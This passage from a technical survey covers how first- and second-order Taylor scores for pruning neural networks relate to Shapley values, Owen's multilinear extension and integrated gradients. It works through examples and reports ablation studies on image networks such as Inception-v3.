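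Mozer and Smolensky also found that the choice of loss can reverse a ranking. They trained a network to switch on when inputs A and B were both on, or when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the rule about A and B, which by their count accounted for 15 of the 16 possible inputs, and another learned the exception. When they measured error as the absolute difference from the target, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. With squared error, the scores were 0.029 and 0.033, so the exception unit ranked first.

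This happened because the derivative of a squared error is proportional to the remaining error. The network learned the exception last, so its error there was larger than on the other 15 inputs, where the gradients were almost zero. Modern classifiers have the same problem. The derivative of the usual loss, −log p, with respect to the correct answer's logit is −(1 − p), which is only −0.01 when the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99. A neuron that produces a confident correct answer can therefore get a very low score. Measuring the effect on a logit instead of the loss avoids this problem.

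### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), used the second-order term to rank individual weights. They made three assumptions. The first was that training had reached a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero and the first-order term vanishes. The second was that the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate costs, which ignores the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian. The third was that terms beyond the second order are negligible. The cost of deleting a weight w is then

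½ × h × w²

where h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, also called its curvature. If all weights had the same curvature, this would give the same ranking as weight size.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the formula on a handwritten-digit recognition network with 2,578 adjustable parameters. The full Hessian would have had about 6.5 million entries, but computing its diagonal took about as much work as computing a gradient. Deleting parameters in order of this score raised the training error significantly less than deleting the smallest parameters first. The sum of the scores predicted the rise in error well for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the parameters. After that, the error rose faster than predicted. Le Cun and colleagues attribute this to interactions between parameters and to the higher-order terms they had left out.

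Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1993), objected to ignoring interactions, because the off-diagonal entries were large in every problem they had examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes a weight and adjusts all the others to compensate. The cost of deleting weight q is then

w_q² / (2 × [H⁻¹]_qq)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian and [H⁻¹]_qq is its diagonal entry for that weight. Suppose that two weights both equal 1, that each has a curvature of 1, and that the Hessian entry linking them is 0.9. Setting the first weight to zero costs 0.5 if the second stays at 1. If the second rises to 1.9 at the same time, the cost is only 0.095.

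Hassibi and Stork compared the methods on a nine-weight network that computes exclusive-or, a function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Optimal Brain Damage, Optimal Brain Surgeon and ranking by size each chose a different weight to delete. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still compute exclusive-or, and the other two failed even after retraining.

Optimal Brain Surgeon estimates how much the error rises when a weight is removed and the remaining weights are adjusted to compensate. This makes it better suited to pruning than to explaining a decision. In the example above, it would give the first weight a low score because the second could replace it, even though the network relies on the first.

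### Why the average gradient vanishes

In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) returned to the first-order term and applied it to the activations of whole filters. This avoids computing second derivatives, which made Optimal Brain Damage 30 times slower to compute in their implementation. They say a better implementation could be only 50% slower.

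If training has reached a minimum of the average loss, the derivative of that loss with respect to every weight is zero. Changing a ReLU neuron's gate slightly has the same effect as scaling its incoming weights and bias by the same factor, so the average derivative with respect to the gate is also zero. A strict first-order estimate of how much removing a neuron raises the average loss would therefore be zero for every neuron, whether or not the network depends on it.

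The gradients on individual inputs do not vanish, but they are positive on some inputs and negative on others and would cancel in an average. Molchanov and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of activation times gradient for each input before averaging. If these products follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ × √(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The paper describes this average as proportional to the variance, but it is proportional to the standard deviation. In that case, the score measures how much a neuron's first-order effect varies from input to input.

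They tested the score on a VGG-16 network trained to recognize bird species, removing each of its 4,224 filters one at a time and ranking them by the absolute change in loss. Within layers, the Taylor score had an average rank correlation of 0.73 with this ranking, compared with 0.59 for Optimal Brain Damage and 0.27 for weight size. Across all layers together, the Taylor correlation was only 0.14, but rescaling each layer's scores to the same overall size raised it to 0.73.

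Part of the problem across layers probably arises because the formula averages over the positions in a filter's grid. Removing a filter removes every position, so the first-order estimate of the change in loss is the sum over positions. With standard 224-pixel images, VGG-16's grids shrink from 224 × 224 in the first layers to 14 × 14 in the last, so averaging divides scores in the first layers by a number 256 times larger than in the last.

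The 2016 score was not always the best. For AlexNet, an older image network trained on ImageNet photographs, the score's correlation across layers was 0.55 even after rescaling, while Optimal Brain Damage reached 0.72 and plain weight size 0.67, both without rescaling.

### Squaring and Fisher information

Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, replaced the absolute value with a square. They define a neuron's importance as the squared change in loss when it is removed. The first-order estimate of this is the squared derivative of the neuron's gate:

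(∂L/∂z)²

The method computes the derivative on each minibatch, a small group of training examples, then squares it and averages the squares over many minibatches. Squaring first keeps positive and negative derivatives from cancelling. If a neuron's gate has a derivative of 0.3 on one minibatch and −0.3 on the next, averaging first gives 0, but squaring first gives 0.09. Derivatives of 0.01 and −0.01 would also average to 0, but their squares average to 0.0001.

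Squaring separately for each minibatch keeps derivatives from cancelling between minibatches, but they can still cancel within one. If a gate's derivative has mean m and variance s² across examples, the expected score for minibatches of B independent examples is m² + s²/B. At convergence m is zero, so a larger minibatch shrinks every score by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. Before convergence, a larger minibatch gives the mean more weight relative to the variance.

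The squared score is closely related to Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's predicted probabilities depend on a parameter. For a gate, Fisher information is the average squared derivative of the logarithm of the predicted probability. With the usual loss, squaring the gate's derivative for each example and then averaging estimates this. The definition averages over answers drawn from the model's own predictions, while the score uses the correct answers from the dataset. The two agree if the model's probabilities match how often each answer is right.

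This relation explains how a first-order score can be informative when the average first-order effect is zero. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (Laurent, Ballas and colleagues, 2020) notes that Fisher information is the second derivative of the KL divergence between a model's predictions before and after a change in its parameters. Setting a gate from 1 to 0 changes it by −1, so the resulting divergence is about half the gate's Fisher information. For a well-fitted model, Fisher information is also close to the curvature of the loss. Half the average squared derivative is therefore close to the second-order estimate that Optimal Brain Damage would give if applied to gates, even though it is computed from first derivatives.

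Hassibi and Stork built their Hessian from products of first derivatives. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) describes several later methods that replace the Hessian with Fisher information.

### What squaring loses

Unlike Shapley values, squared scores cannot distinguish a helpful neuron from a harmful one. If removing one neuron raises the loss by 0.1 and removing another lowers it by 0.1, both have a squared importance of 0.01.

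Ignoring the sign of the change in loss seems to do little harm in pruning and may even help. In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues directly measured how removing each filter changed the loss, then used those measurements to compare two pruning orders. Starting with the filters whose removal changed the loss least in either direction kept accuracy higher than starting with those whose removal lowered it most. The researchers suggest that large changes accumulate and make the network unstable, even when each looks beneficial alone.

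The 2019 study found the same pattern with Optimal Brain Damage. Its squared scores correlated well with measured importance in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. But Optimal Brain Damage prunes by signed scores, so it removed the neurons with negative curvature first, and the network's performance deteriorated quickly.

Explaining a decision usually requires the sign of a neuron's effect. The signed product of activation and gradient is generally nonzero for a single input. Averaging it within a class keeps effects on different classes from cancelling. Li and Bhaskara (2025), in *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning*, use such a score to choose which neurons to train further, although they take the absolute value for each class. They found that ranking neurons by their highest score on any class was too sensitive to single classes and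 lowered overall accuracy, so they average selected quantiles of the class scores.

### Adding up the weights of a neuron

There are two ways to combine the first-order effects of a neuron's incoming weights into one score. The first adds the products of weight and gradient and squares the sum, which treats the weights as a group. The second squares each product and adds the squares. For weights of 0.5 and −0.2 with gradients of 0.1 and 0.3, the products are 0.05 and −0.06. The group score is (−0.01)² = 0.0001, and the sum of squares is 0.0025 + 0.0036 = 0.0061, 61 times larger.

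Removing the neuron sets both weights to zero at once, so their first-order effects on the loss cancel. The group score is therefore the correct first-order estimate, and it equals the squared derivative of the loss with respect to the neuron's gate. The sum of squares measures how sensitive the loss is to each weight separately.

However, the group score did badly when Molchanov and colleagues computed it from large sets of weights, and in 2019 they used the sum of squares for weights and the group score only for gates. They attribute the poor results to average gradients, which tend to zero at convergence. Batch normalization is a more specific cause in many networks.

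### Batch normalization and the position of the gate

Batch normalization is a step that many image networks apply after a convolution. It takes a filter's outputs over a minibatch, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. If a gate z multiplies the filter's output x just before this step, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ are multiplied by z as well:

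(zx − zμ) / (zσ) = (x − μ) / σ

Batch normalization cancels the scaling from a gate placed before it, so the gate's derivative is almost zero. (It is not exactly zero because batch normalization adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Yet setting the gate to zero removes all the information the filter carries about the input. The same cancellation makes the group score of the filter's weights nearly zero. A gate placed after batch normalization does not cancel, and its derivative reflects both the learned scale and the learned shift.

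Molchanov and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10. For the first convolution in each block (conv1), the first-order score had a rank correlation of 0.955 with measured importance when the gate came after batch normalization. Moving the gate before batch normalization cut the correlation to 0.275. They say only that batch normalization significantly affects the score, but two other results fit the explanation above. The correlation stayed at 0.811 for the second convolution in each block, which has no batch normalization directly after it before its output joins the rest of the network. The conv1 correlation also fell less, from 0.775 to 0.642, when each example's contribution was squared separately. Contributions cancel only when added together, so squaring them first preserves some information.

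### The 2019 correlation study

Molchanov and colleagues then compared several scores on three larger networks trained on ImageNet. They removed each filter in turn, recorded the change in loss on a few thousand images, and calculated how well each score reproduced the resulting ranking. The table gives rank correlations across all layers.

| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG11 | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
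| Squared Taylor score, gate after batch normalization | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.932 |
| Squared Taylor score, summed over weights | 0.874 | 0.983 | 0.817 |
| Weight size | 0.587 | 0.812 | 0.300 |
| 2016 Taylor score on activations | 0.287 | 0.968 | 0.472 |

The 2016 score worked well on VGG11, which is a plain sequence of layers, but poorly on ResNet-101 and DenseNet-201, which have connections that skip layers. Molchanov and colleagues attribute the poor results to the rescaling step, which assumes that all layers are equally important; the gate score needs no rescaling.

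The study was strong evidence that a first-order score could replace direct measurement for ranking filters in the image networks of its time. But the high correlations partly reflect differences between layers, which are easier to rank than filters within one layer. Within layers, the gate score's average correlation was 0.870 for ResNet-101 and 0.849 for DenseNet-201. The study also computed its reference ranking by removing one filter at a time, so even a score that matched it perfectly would tend to miss redundant neurons, as the leave-one-out score does.

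### When many neurons are removed

The estimate becomes less accurate as more of the network is removed. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning*, tested this on a network that predicts the energy of a group of atoms. They removed the lowest-scoring blocks of features from one layer and compared the measured change in predicted energy with the sum of the first-order estimates. With 25% removed, the estimate was 1.95 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom and the measured change was 2.01. With 75% removed, the estimate was 37.5 and the measured change was 46.6. The correlation between estimated and measured changes across groups of atoms fell from 0.997 to 0.876. Recomputing the scores after each small removal raised the estimate at 75% to 45.7, against a measured 46.6.

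These conditions favour a Taylor score. Wang and colleagues removed the blocks with the smallest estimated effects, and they predicted changes in the network's output, whose gradient does not vanish when training converges. *Efficient Joint Optimization of Layer-Adaptive Weight Pruning in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also reports that Taylor estimates closely match measured changes in output, with errors that grow once more than about half the weights are removed.

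### Flat regions and saturation

A Taylor score can also miss a single important neuron. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 5 and inhibits neuron B, whose input would otherwise be 3. B's input is then 3 − 5 = −2, and its ReLU outputs zero. A slight change in A leaves B at zero, so the gradient through B is zero and this path adds nothing to A's score. But removing A raises B's output to 3. The second-order term does not capture this effect either, because the ReLU's second derivative at −2 is also zero.

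*AtP* (2024) finds the same kind of error in the attention blocks of language models, where a softmax decides how much each token draws on the others. The derivative of an attention weight α with respect to its own score is α(1 − α), which is about 0.001 when α is 0.001. If the score rises by 7, a first-order estimate gives a new weight of 0.008, but the actual weight is about 0.52. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the general rule that a small attention weight becomes large only once its score has changed by about log(1/α), which is 6.9 here. *AtP\** greatly reduces these errors by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the first-order estimate only for the layers after it.

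Gradient estimates can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares the estimated and measured effects of replacing the signal on each connection between components of a language model with its value on a different prompt. The estimates explained 27% of the variance in the measured effects and were, on average, about twice as large. In the case the paper examines closely, the effect levelled off as the signal moved toward its replacement value, so the initial slope overstated the total effect.

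### Does a second-order term help?

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) shows that the leading error of a first-order estimate depends on the curvature in the direction of the change, and proposes a second-order correction. The correction should help when the loss curves smoothly, but not in flat regions like the one around neuron B.

Evidence from pruning is mixed on how much second-order scores improve on first-order ones. In a network with one layer of 100 neurons, *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network* (2017) found that second-order scores consistently did better, although both were much less reliable than measuring each removal directly. The gains in larger networks were small. For ResNet-18, Molchanov and colleagues found a correlation across all layers of 0.957 for the second-order score and 0.924 for the first-order one. They didn't have enough memory to compute second derivatives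 for the ImageNet networks.

Laurent and colleagues removed 95.6% of the weights from two CIFAR-10 networks in 140 steps, recomputing the scores at each step. The loss of a modified VGG11 changed by 0.90 with first-order scores, 0.86 with second-order scores and 1.84 with ranking by weight size. For a modified ResNet-18, the changes were 1.36, 1.22 and 2.23. Optimal Brain Damage, which drops the gradient term from its second-order score, gave a change of 1.95 on the ResNet-18. Laurent and colleagues keep that term because common training methods stop before the loss reaches a minimum and pruning moves the network further away from one.

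A more accurate estimate of the change in loss just after pruning may also matter less to an engineer who plans to retrain. Laurent and colleagues found that this change had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with the final increase in error for VGG11, and 0.20 for ResNet-18.

In large language models, memory limits the computation of even first-order scores. Storing a gradient for every weight takes about as much memory as the weights. *TriSP* (2026) describes methods that avoid this by computing scores from small added matrices. Li and Bhaskara estimate the gradient from forward passes alone, which takes no more memory than running the model. Scoring with gates requires only one derivative per neuron, but the backward pass must still keep the activations of earlier layers in memory.

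## How Taylor scores and Shapley values are related

A Taylor score estimates the effect of removing one neuron from the intact network, while a Shapley value averages the neuron's effect over many partly disabled networks. A Taylor expansion can also estimate the effect of removing any set of neurons, and if it stops at the second order, a short formula gives estimated Shapley values without sampling. Game theory also shows that the Shapley value is the average of a derivative along a path from the fully ablated network to the intact one. A first-order Taylor score measures such a derivative only at the intact end of the path.

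### The Shapley value of a quadratic approximation

Let wᵢ be the quantity that removal sets to zero. It can be a weight, or a neuron's gate, in which case it equals 1. Let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to it, and let Hᵢⱼ be the Hessian entry for i and j. The second-order estimate of how much the loss rises when a set R is removed is

C(R) = −Σ over i in R of gᵢwᵢ + ½ Σ over i and j in R of Hᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ

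The double sum counts each pair twice, so a pair contributes Hᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ in total. This is the pair's interaction, which is the change in loss from removing both neurons minus the sum of the changes from removing each one alone.

Now use this estimate as the payoff in a neuron game. Suppose neuron i joins while a set R of other neurons is still missing. Its marginal contribution is the cost it saves:

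C(R ∪ {i}) − C(R) = −gᵢwᵢ + ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ² + wᵢ × Σ over j in R of Hᵢⱼwⱼ

Only the last term depends on which neurons are missing. In a random order, any other neuron j arrives after i half the time, so it is missing with probability ½. Averaging over all orders therefore halves every interaction:

φᵢ = −gᵢwᵢ + ½wᵢ × Σ over all j of Hᵢⱼwⱼ

The sum runs over all neurons, including i itself. The formula is exact for the quadratic game, and the Shapley values add up to C(N), the estimated effect of removing all the neurons.

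If the expansion stops at the first order, the Hessian terms disappear and φᵢ = −gᵢwᵢ, which is the first-order Taylor score. A neuron then contributes the same amount to every coalition it joins, so its leave-one-out score is also −gᵢwᵢ.

The scores first differ in their second-order terms. The leave-one-out loss increase is −gᵢwᵢ + ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ², which uses only the diagonal of the Hessian. The Shapley value adds half of each of the neuron's interactions with other neurons. Redundant neurons have positive interactions, which raise their Shapley values, because removing them together increases the loss by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone. Neurons that are useless without each other have negative interactions, which lower their Shapley values.

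Redundancy between weights raises their Shapley values but lowers their scores under Optimal Brain Surgeon, Hassibi and Stork's pruning method, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for a removal. In the earlier example of two weights linked by a Hessian entry of 0.9, removing one raises the loss by 0.5 and removing both raises it by 1.9, so each has a Shapley value of 0.95. Optimal Brain Surgeon gives each a score of only 0.095.

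The sums in the formula are the entries of a single matrix-vector product, Hw. Software can compute this product without building the whole Hessian, using a small multiple of the computation needed for a gradient. For the 459,000 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, the whole Hessian would have about 211 billion entries.

A formula in the 2019 pruning study by Molchanov and colleagues contains the same expression. Their second-order importance of parameter m is

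(gₘwₘ − ½wₘHₘW)²

where Hₘ is the whole row of the Hessian for that parameter and W is the list of all parameters. Without the square, this is −φₘ. They present it as an estimate of the cost of removing one parameter, for which only the diagonal entry is needed. The Shapley interpretation follows from the derivation above and is not their claim. Their experiments do not test it either, because they used a diagonal Hessian to save computation and compared the scores with a ranking made by removing one filter at a time.

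### An example with duplicate neurons

Consider a network with three neurons whose performance score is

50 + 30(a + b − ab) + 10c

where a, b and c are the gates of neurons A, B and C. A and B are duplicates, since either one is enough to earn the 30 points. The intact network scores 90, and the network with all three ablated scores 50.

Removing A alone changes nothing because B still earns the 30 points. The first derivative with respect to a is 30(1 − b), which is zero when b = 1, and the second is zero everywhere. But if the loss is minus the score, the Hessian entry linking A and B is 30, so the full-row formula gives each of them ½ × 30 = 15. The Shapley value is also 15, since A contributes 30 points when it is added before B and nothing when it is added after.

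| Score | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| First-order Taylor | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Second-order, diagonal Hessian | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Second-order, full row | 15 | 15 | 10 | 40 |
| Shapley value | 15 | 15 | 10 | 40 |

The first three scores rank C first, and the other two rank it last. Only the last two, each summed over the three neurons, equal the 40 points that the neurons provide together, but they do not show that an engineer could delete either A or B without losing any points.

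### Averaging a derivative from 0 to 1

The second link comes from the mathematician Guillermo Owen (1972), who introduced a continuous version of a cooperative game in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*. Instead of being present or absent, each neuron i is present with probability xᵢ, independently of the others. The multilinear extension f is the expected payoff:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ over all S of V(S) × (product of xᵢ for i in S) × (product of 1 − xᵢ for i outside S)

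When every xᵢ is 0 or 1, f equals the original payoff V. Between those points, it is linear in each variable separately.

Now set all the probabilities to the same value t and let fᵢ(t) be the derivative of f with respect to xᵢ. This derivative is neuron i's average marginal contribution when each of the other neurons is present with probability t. Owen's theorem states that

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ fᵢ(t) dt

We can see why by giving every neuron a random arrival time between 0 and 1. All orders are then equally likely, and when a neuron arrives at time t, each of the others is already present with probability t.

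In the example, A's derivative is 30(1 − t). It falls from 30 to 0 as t rises, so its average is 15. C's derivative is always 10.

Other scores are equal to this derivative at particular values of t. At t = 1, all the other neurons are present, so fᵢ(1) is the leave-one-out score. In *Multilinear extensions and the Banzhaf value* (1975), Owen showed that the derivative at t = ½ is the Banzhaf index. The variant that Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues use for pruning is the derivative at their chosen probability d.

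In the quadratic game, fᵢ(t) is a straight line. It equals the leave-one-out cost at t = 1, and at t = 0 it is higher by the sum of the neuron's interactions. Its average is therefore the leave-one-out cost plus half that sum, as in the formula above. Because the line's average is also its value at t = 1/2, the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index are equal in any quadratic game.

Owen's integral also gives a way to estimate Shapley values. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, estimate the derivative at 11 or 21 evenly spaced values of t and combine the results. Their players are the input features of a model that they retrain for every coalition. To save evaluations, they give extra weight to very small and very large coalitions, so the result is not exactly the Shapley value. They argue that this matters little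 for ranking. They could compute exact Shapley values in four settings, and ranking by those values was best in only one of them at picking the features whose deletion hurt the retrained model most.

### Integrated gradients and the Aumann-Shapley value

The multilinear extension treats a gate of 0.5 as a 50% chance that the neuron is present, whereas in a Taylor score it means that the next layer receives half the neuron's activation. In a plain ReLU network without biases, for example, halving every activation in a layer halves all the logits and leaves the predicted label unchanged, but deleting a random half of the layer's neurons can sharply reduce accuracy.

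Let F be the network's performance as a function of its actual gates. Raising all the gates together from 0 to 1 and averaging each derivative gives

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂zᵢ at gates (t, …, t)) dt

If performance is minus the loss, the first-order Taylor score is the value inside this integral at t = 1. The average is an application of integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced to measure the importance of input features such as pixels. For each feature, the method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies by the feature's change from baseline to input. For gates, the baseline is 0 and the change is 1. The integrated-gradients scores add up to the difference in performance between the two ends of the path.

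Sundararajan and colleagues point out that economists already had this formula, the Aumann-Shapley value, for dividing a project's cost among participants whose demands can vary continuously. It is a limit of ordinary Shapley values. If every neuron is cut into many thin slices and all the slices are added in random order, each neuron will be about half complete when the whole network is, so the gates rise almost together. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) shows more generally that, as players are divided ever more finely, their Shapley values converge to the Aumann-Shapley value when this limit exists.

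A derivative taken only at the end of the path can overstate contributions as well as miss them. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, consider a company whose spending is the product of the amount it buys, the price and the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the derivative at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, a total of 130.5. Averaging the derivatives along the straight path gives 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86. The final derivatives are too large because each is calculated with the other two factors already at their higher values. First-order scores likewise overstate the total contribution of neurons whose effects multiply in this way.

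Sun and Sundararajan also proved that the Aumann-Shapley method agrees with averaging over orders for all starting and final values exactly when the function is a sum of a multilinear function and functions of one variable each. The quadratic approximation has this form, since its cross terms are multilinear and each square involves one variable. The Shapley value, the full-row second-order score and integrated gradients over the gates are therefore identical in the quadratic game and in the example with duplicates.

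Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ in a real network. Suppose two neurons have activations of 1 and 3, and the output is the smaller of the two. As both activations grow in proportion from zero, the first is always smaller, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. The Shapley value gives each neuron ½, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. For a ranking meant to predict the effects of ablation, the Shapley value seems better here, because removing the second neuron reduces the output to zero, yet integrated gradients give it no credit.

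The main advantage of integrated gradients is speed. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough, and each one covers all the players. In contrast, a single untruncated pass of permutation sampling over the filters of Inception-v3 takes more than 17,000 evaluations.

### The same formula for training updates

The derivation of the quadratic game works for any set of small changes, not only removals. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) applies it to training examples. The payoff is the change in a validation loss after one training step that uses only the chosen examples. To first order, an example's Shapley value is minus the step size times the dot product of its gradient and the validation gradient. The second-order term divides the value of near-identical examples among them. In GPT-2 training, the first-order estimate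 of the loss change was generally within 10% of the true value and the second-order estimate within 4%. This accuracy depends on each training step being small.

*DualSFT*, a method for choosing which parameters and examples to use when fine-tuning a language model, extends the result to parameters. Chen, Yang and Wu (2026), who propose it in *One Algorithm, Two Goals*, define one game whose players are updates to individual parameters and another whose players are training examples. In the first game, a coalition of parameters takes one gradient step while all the others keep their old values. The payoff is the resulting drop in validation loss. For the second-order approximation of this game, they prove that the Shapley value of updating parameter d is

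ηv_d G_d − ½η²G_d(HG)_d

where η is the step size, v is the validation gradient, G is the total training gradient and H is the Hessian of the validation loss. The proof uses the same step as the derivation above, that each other player comes first in half of all orders. The formula is also the same, except that each parameter changes by −ηG_d instead of −w_d, and the sign is reversed because the payoff is a gain. They also show that the parameter scores and the example scores are the column sums and row sums of one matrix.

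The theorem is exact for the approximate game, but the scores do not rank parameters by how much a trained model depends on them. In this game, an absent parameter keeps its old value instead of being set to zero, so an essential parameter that needs no further training can have a score of zero.

DualSFT replaces the Hessian with a diagonal approximation taken from the optimizer. On Llama-3.2-3B after a short warm-up, the diagonal and full-Hessian rankings of parameters had a correlation of 0.90. Adding the diagonal term raised the correlation between predicted and measured rankings of parameter sets from 0.49 to 0.79. Interactions between parameters seem to matter little for ranking small updates like these, but this is weak evidence about ablation, which makes much larger changes.

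### Model Shapley and blockwise Fisher information

Chu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Shapley*, use a second-order approximation to estimate Shapley values for the parameters of large language models. To make the calculation manageable, they replace the Hessian with blockwise Fisher information, which averages products of first derivatives and keeps only those for pairs of parameters in the same block. With 1,000 parameters in ten equal blocks, this leaves 100,000 of the million matrix entries. The method takes one gradient backpropagation, and they use the scores to choose parameters for fine-tuning and compression.

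Fisher information makes the interaction term easy to compute. If gᵢ now stands for the derivative on a single example, putting Fisher information into the quadratic formula gives parameter i an interaction term of

½ × average over examples of [gᵢwᵢ × Σ over j in the same block of gⱼwⱼ]

No matrix is necessary, because each example requires only the parameter's own product and the sum for its block. However, interactions between blocks count as zero, so a parameter gets no credit for a signal it shares with a parameter in another block.

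Fisher information can also miss redundancy within a block when one neuron is an idle backup for another. In the example with duplicates, the derivative for A is zero while B is active, so every product that includes that derivative is also zero. A score based on Fisher information would therefore rank A as unimportant, even though the full Hessian gives it 15 points. Fisher information detects redundancy when both neurons affect the output, for example when each supplies half of the same signal to a logit.

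### Where the quadratic approximation breaks down

The quadratic formula uses only derivatives at the intact network, but most coalitions in the Shapley value are far from it. For smooth functions, Chen and colleagues bound the error of a second-order estimate by a constant times the cube of the size of the change. Their changes are small training steps, whereas ablation moves each removed neuron's gate from 1 to 0. Removing 100 neurons moves the gates ten times as far in Euclidean distance as removing one, so the bound becomes 1,000 times larger. The bound may not hold for ReLU networks, because their derivatives can jump.

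The formula fails when three neurons are interchangeable. Suppose that any one of A, B and D is enough to supply the same 30 points. Each has a Shapley value of 10. But removing any one or two of them loses no points, so all the first and second derivatives at the intact network are zero, and so are the three full-row scores. In general, the effect of k interchangeable neurons first appears in the derivatives of order k. The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found for words after "an" may be an example, since removing any one had almost no effect and removing all six had a very large one.

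The formula can also fail for a single neuron with no interactions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, every derivative is zero, so a Taylor expansion of any order gives no change in output when the neuron is removed by setting x to 0. The output actually falls by 1. Integrated gradients give the right answer because the path from 0 to 2 includes the part where the function rises.

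The collapse of performance in large networks causes a further problem. Inception-v3 stops working after losing about a tenth of its filters, so in Owen's integral a filter's derivative is close to zero for most values of t below 0.9. A straight line fitted at t = 1 cannot follow this curve. The Banzhaf index and the Shapley value are equal in a quadratic game, but here the Banzhaf index would be near zero for almost every filter, while the Shapley values must add up to nearly the whole accuracy of the network.

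Recomputing the Taylor scores as the network changes keeps each estimate closer to the point where its derivatives were calculated. Molchanov and colleagues found that a filter's contribution changes during pruning, and they usually removed only about 2% of the original filters before scoring the rest again. Rescoring makes each removal decision more reliable, but it does not recover the original network's Shapley values, because each new set of scores applies to a smaller network.

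## Testing the rankings in image networks

The most direct test of a ranking is to remove the highest-ranked neurons and see what the network can no longer do. If the ranking is good, removing a few of them should destroy the chosen behaviour, and removing the same number of random neurons should do much less damage. In 2020, Ghorbani and Zou tested Shapley values this way on Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters, and on SqueezeNet.

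### A few critical filters

For Inception-v3, they split the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet into halves. They estimated Shapley values on one half with their bandit algorithm, TMAB-Shapley, using accuracy over all thousand classes as the value function. They then removed filters by mean ablation and measured accuracy on the other half. Removing the top 10 filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters left it unchanged. Removing the top 30, fewer than one filter in 500, reduced it to chance.

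The random control shows that these filters differ from randomly chosen ones, but it doesn't explain why. The top 100 were more common in early layers, where the highest-ranked filters respond to simple properties such as vertical stripes. Such a filter may rank high because later layers depend on the information it carries. It may also rank high because replacing its output with a constant disturbs every later layer, damage that Li and Janson call spoofing. Mean ablation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

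### Filters for a single class

Ghorbani and Zou next looked for filters that matter to one class, using recall on that class as the value function. They estimated the values from 25 images of the class and tested them on 25 others. To avoid selecting filters that matter to every class, they first excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. In each of the four classes they report, carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells, removing the top 40 filters sharply reduced recall on the class but not overall accuracy.

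The second result is less surprising because the exclusion step had already taken out the filters most likely to affect overall accuracy. The drop in recall is more informative because it shows that a class can depend heavily on a few filters outside the most important 3,443.

The filters are often easy to interpret. One of the most critical for recognizing zebras responds to diagonal stripes. For dumbbells, one responds to the shape of a dumbbell and another to people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often show someone lifting them. A ranking can therefore reveal that a network relies on something that often appears with an object but isn't part of it.

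Zhou and colleagues found a similar concentration without using Shapley values. In the last convolutional layer of their place-recognition network, they repeatedly removed the filter whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Averaged over classes, removing five filters lowered accuracy on the class by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing filters at random had a negligible effect.

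This greedy search would have been a stronger baseline for Shapley values than the leave-one-out score, because each step accounts for the filters already removed. It would also have been feasible, since choosing 20 filters from Inception-v3 takes about 344,000 evaluations, while the Shapley estimates required millions. However, each evaluation would need enough images to detect small differences.

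### Repairing a network by removing filters

If some filters lower a network's accuracy, removing them might improve the network without retraining. Ghorbani and Zou tested this on the SqueezeNet gender classifier, which they had trained on photographs of celebrities. Their value function was accuracy on PPB, a collection of faces that represents Black women, white women, Black men and white men equally. They estimated the values on half of the images, removed the filters with the most negative values and tested the network on the other half. Accuracy on Black women's faces rose from 54.7%, little better than guessing, to 81.9%. Average accuracy on PPB rose from 84.9% to 91.7%, and accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell only slightly.

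If the four groups are equally large, average accuracy on the three groups other than Black women was 95.0% both before and after the repair. Ghorbani and Zou report a substantial improvement for white women, so accuracy on men must then have fallen, which the averages don't show. The removal may simply have made the network more likely to answer "female".
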